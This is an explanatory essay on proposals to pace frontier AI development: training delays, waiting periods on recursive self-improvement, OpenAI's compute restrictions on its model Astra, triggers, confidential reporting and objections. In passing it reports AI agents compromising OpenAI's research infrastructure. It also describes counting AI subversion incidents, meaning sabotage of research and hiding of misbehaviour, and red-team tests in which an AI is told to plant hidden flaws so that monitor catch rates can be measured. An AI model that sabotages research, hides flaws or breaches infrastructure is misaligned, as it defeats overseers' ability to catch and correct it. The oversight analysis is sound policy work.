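A company can also wait before training its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models' weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the run moved from November to January, and that Anthropic used the time to shift staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues. A single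 delay like this postpones later models but doesn't change the pace afterwards. It may also set progress back by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep finding improvements to include in the run.

### How much time a wait would buy

In Chan and colleagues' example, the first of nine doublings takes 4.5 months, each later one is shorter, and all nine take about 17 months. If the company had to stop all research for three months between doublings, the eight pauses would add 24 months and raise the total to about 41.

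The waits also keep software from doubling more than once every three months, however good it gets. That maximum pace is only 1.5 times the pace at the start of the example. Without the waits, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks.

This assumes that research stops during the wait, which is a much stricter rule than anyone at the leading companies has proposed. If the rule only keeps the newest model out of research, people and older models can continue the research. The table shows the results of the growth equation for both cases. The second case assumes that each model joins the research as soon as its own wait ends.

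| Wait after each doubling | Nine doublings if research stops | Nine doublings if older models keep working | Fastest possible pace if research stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 months | 17 months | No cap |
| 14 days | 21 months | 20 months | 10 times the starting pace |
| 60 days | 33 months | 27 months | 2.3 times |
| 3 months | 41 months | 31 months | 1.5 times |

If older models keep working during a three-month wait, the wait still adds 14 months, but it no longer limits how short a doubling can get. By the seventh doubling, the older models work fast enough to finish the next improvement before the wait on the previous one ends. The ninth doubling takes less than two months, and later ones take even less.

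The result also depends on how often the wait applies. The table assumes a wait after every doubling, but a real rule would probably apply to each new model. If a company fitted three doublings into each model, nine doublings would include only two waits. Even if work stopped completely for three months at each wait, the 17 months would grow only to 23. A company could also improve one model in many small steps, none large enough to count as a new model. A rule could deal with both problems by counting all the gains since the last wait.

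These numbers come from an idealised equation and would change with its inputs, but they help show how little a 14-day wait does. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes a similar calculation. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point of no return. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and only if no progress happened during them. He thinks six generations may be far too many, in which case the waits would add even less time.

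A short wait could still be useful if people had a specific use for it. But 14 days is less than half the length of a 30-day government review, so the new model could start work on its successor before officials decided. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time to finish the review and act on its findings.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI has published some evidence on what happens to research when a company restricts one of its models. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the system that runs its training environments and then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. On August 7, early evidence suggested that its model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities under OpenAI's safety framework. The company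 then restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments.

Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the decline. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says the compute "moved rather than stopped." The changes in allocation imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

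The figures cover one week at one company, and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Progress may also have slowed by more than 2%. Researchers had presumably been giving Astra the chips because they expected to learn more that way, so the experiments they switched to were probably less valuable. But a training method discovered on a weaker model may also work on Astra.

The restrictions did reduce work on the model that worried OpenAI, by more than half. So a rule aimed at a single model can help contain that model, but it's a poor way to slow research as a whole. To do that, a rule would have to cover every model above some level of ability, or limit the total computing power used for capabilities research.

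OpenAI concludes that debates about the pace of AI should also consider how to use the computing power that new controls free up, and safety research is one option. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research on making future models more capable, so safety and security staff can use the new model from the first day. If Anthropic also gave them the chips that the new model would otherwise have used for capabilities research, they would have a two-week head start with the best model available. If not, much of that computing power would probably go to capabilities research with older models, as at OpenAI.

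### What would trigger a slowdown

The first proposals of 2026 were about preparing to slow down later. In June, Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

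The statement doesn't specify when anyone should use these tools. The Decoder points out that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and that the signatories disagree among themselves. This vagueness probably helped the statement attract so many signatures, but it also means the signatures aren't evidence that 1,200 employees want to slow down now.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must now slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The same month, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a statement that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

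*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, contains a more precise proposal. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. During that time, a company couldn't use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. Parekh describes pacing of the frontier as a set of capability thresholds that would block training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

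Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a much stricter bill, in September. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

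Companies' safety frameworks contain triggers too. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", for example, depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Some of METR's estimates for the company are above that threshold and some are below, so people can argue for months about whether such a trigger has been met while research continues.

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra depended on what the model could do, and the company acted on preliminary evidence. Acting on such evidence is faster but causes some false alarms. But a model's hacking ability doesn't measure how much it speeds up AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, which would target the pace directly. That would require a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate, for example by withholding their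 best models from tests.

A ban on recursive self-improvement needs to define it, because AI already helps with nearly all AI research. Amodei describes a spectrum from using AI to write code that filters data to AI systems that build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He offers the waiting period as a way to draw a line between these extremes. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, is also working on the problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which arrangements of people and AI systems need stronger safeguards. The arrangement matters because the same model is less worrying when a person approves each experiment than when it plans and runs a month of research by itself.

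### What outsiders would need to see

Any of these triggers would be hard to enforce today, because most of the relevant information is inside the companies. Chan and colleagues point out that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what they must report. They suggest that companies give governments and independent auditors standardised reports, including how they divide AI research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Outsiders need this information to estimate the returns to research effort, and therefore whether progress could sustain itself.

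Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how much AI research is automated and how well people oversee it. Companies might not want to publish some of them, so the paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps combining the results for the whole industry. It names four promising candidates:

- **AI use in high-stakes decisions.** A survey would record how far AI influenced decisions such as which research to pursue, when to start a large training run and whether to deploy a model.
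- **Subversion incidents.** Companies would count cases in which AI systems tried to sabotage research or hide their misbehaviour, and record how serious each one was.
- **The distribution of computing power.** A shift towards running models internally could mean that AI is doing more of the research.
- **Capital's share of research spending.** If a company spends $6 billion on computing power and $4 billion on staff, the share is 60%. A rise to 90% could be a sign that AI is replacing researchers.

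None of these measures is enough on its own. Capital's share also rises if a company simply buys more chips for larger training runs, and a rise in subversion incidents could mean the company has become better at finding them. They are more useful together. For example, according to the paper, it is a serious concern if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while more of its work turns out to contain defects.

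The paper also proposes testing oversight directly. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws in a secure copy of its research environment. The company would then report what percentage of these attempts its monitors caught. This would show whether anyone would notice if the system tried such things, which people need to know before they let AI systems help build their successors. It wouldn't show whether the system would try them without being told to.

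Reports can leave things out, so Chan and colleagues suggest placing outsiders inside the companies, as does Amodei. Parekh compares such evaluators to bank supervisors, and Chan and colleagues mention the US nuclear regulator. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which drew on internal records, shows what such access can achieve. A regulator would also need to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version, even if the public couldn't.

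### The case against slowing down

The most common objection is that a company or country that slows down alone will lose to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in its title. According to Lotz, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström's 84 days would use up almost all of a three-month lead, though they look trivial next to the risk of extinction.

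Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their rivals do. He wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. His argument holds if stopping would delay the catastrophe, but a rival three months behind could soon reach the same point. The length of the delay therefore depends largely on whether one company's decision to stop would lead other companies, or governments, to act.

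A law would solve this problem among American companies by making all of them wait. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require its companies to slow down, with little preparation. The problem is harder to solve with China, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as chip export controls.

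How convincing this is depends on the length of the delay. According to Parekh, Amodei believes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. In the example above, 14-day waits add at most four months over nine doublings, which fits within that lead. Three-month waits add 14 months if older models keep working and 24 if research stops, both longer than the lead. A slowdown that long would need China's agreement, or much stronger restrictions on China's access to chips. The United States and China plan to set up a hotline to report AI incidents, which is a small step towards cooperation.

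Any agreement would also need verification. A delay in training a large model should be relatively easy to check, because the training run occupies a huge number of chips for months. A waiting period is harder to check, since inspectors would need to know what a model is being used for as well as where it is running. Suppose the new model fixes a fault in a computing cluster shared by safety and capabilities researchers. The fix improves security and also speeds up work on the model's successor. OpenAI's figures on Astra at least show that a company can track computing power by type of model. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of verifying agreements, oversee data centres more closely and prepare to pause particular kinds of AI research there.

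Slower progress would also delay AI's benefits. In the September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is right, even a one-year delay could lead to many deaths. A waiting period would restrict only the use of a finished model to improve other models, so hospitals and drug researchers could still use it. The harm would come from the later arrival of its successors, and would be smaller where clinical trials, rather than the quality of AI, limit medical progress.

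Others suspect the companies' motives. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially since Anthropic was winning that race.

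It is reasonable to suspect that a leading company would support a waiting period to protect itself, but the wait would be an odd way to do that. The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it wouldn't burden small competitors. If only models that advance the frontier triggered the wait, the leader would have to wait while a follower caught up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. A leading company could still benefit by influencing how the law defines the frontier or who counts as an independent evaluator. Having people outside the companies write those definitions would address this.

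Governments could also abuse the power to slow research, a danger that Chan and colleagues want policymakers to weigh against the risks of an unchecked intelligence explosion. A fixed waiting period with a public trigger would leave officials little room for favouritism, but it couldn't adapt if a model turned out to be much more dangerous than expected. Amodei's proposal gives an agency discretion to extend the wait, which makes the rule more flexible but easier to misuse. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and letting companies challenge its decisions in court would limit misuse, although a court case could easily outlast the wait.
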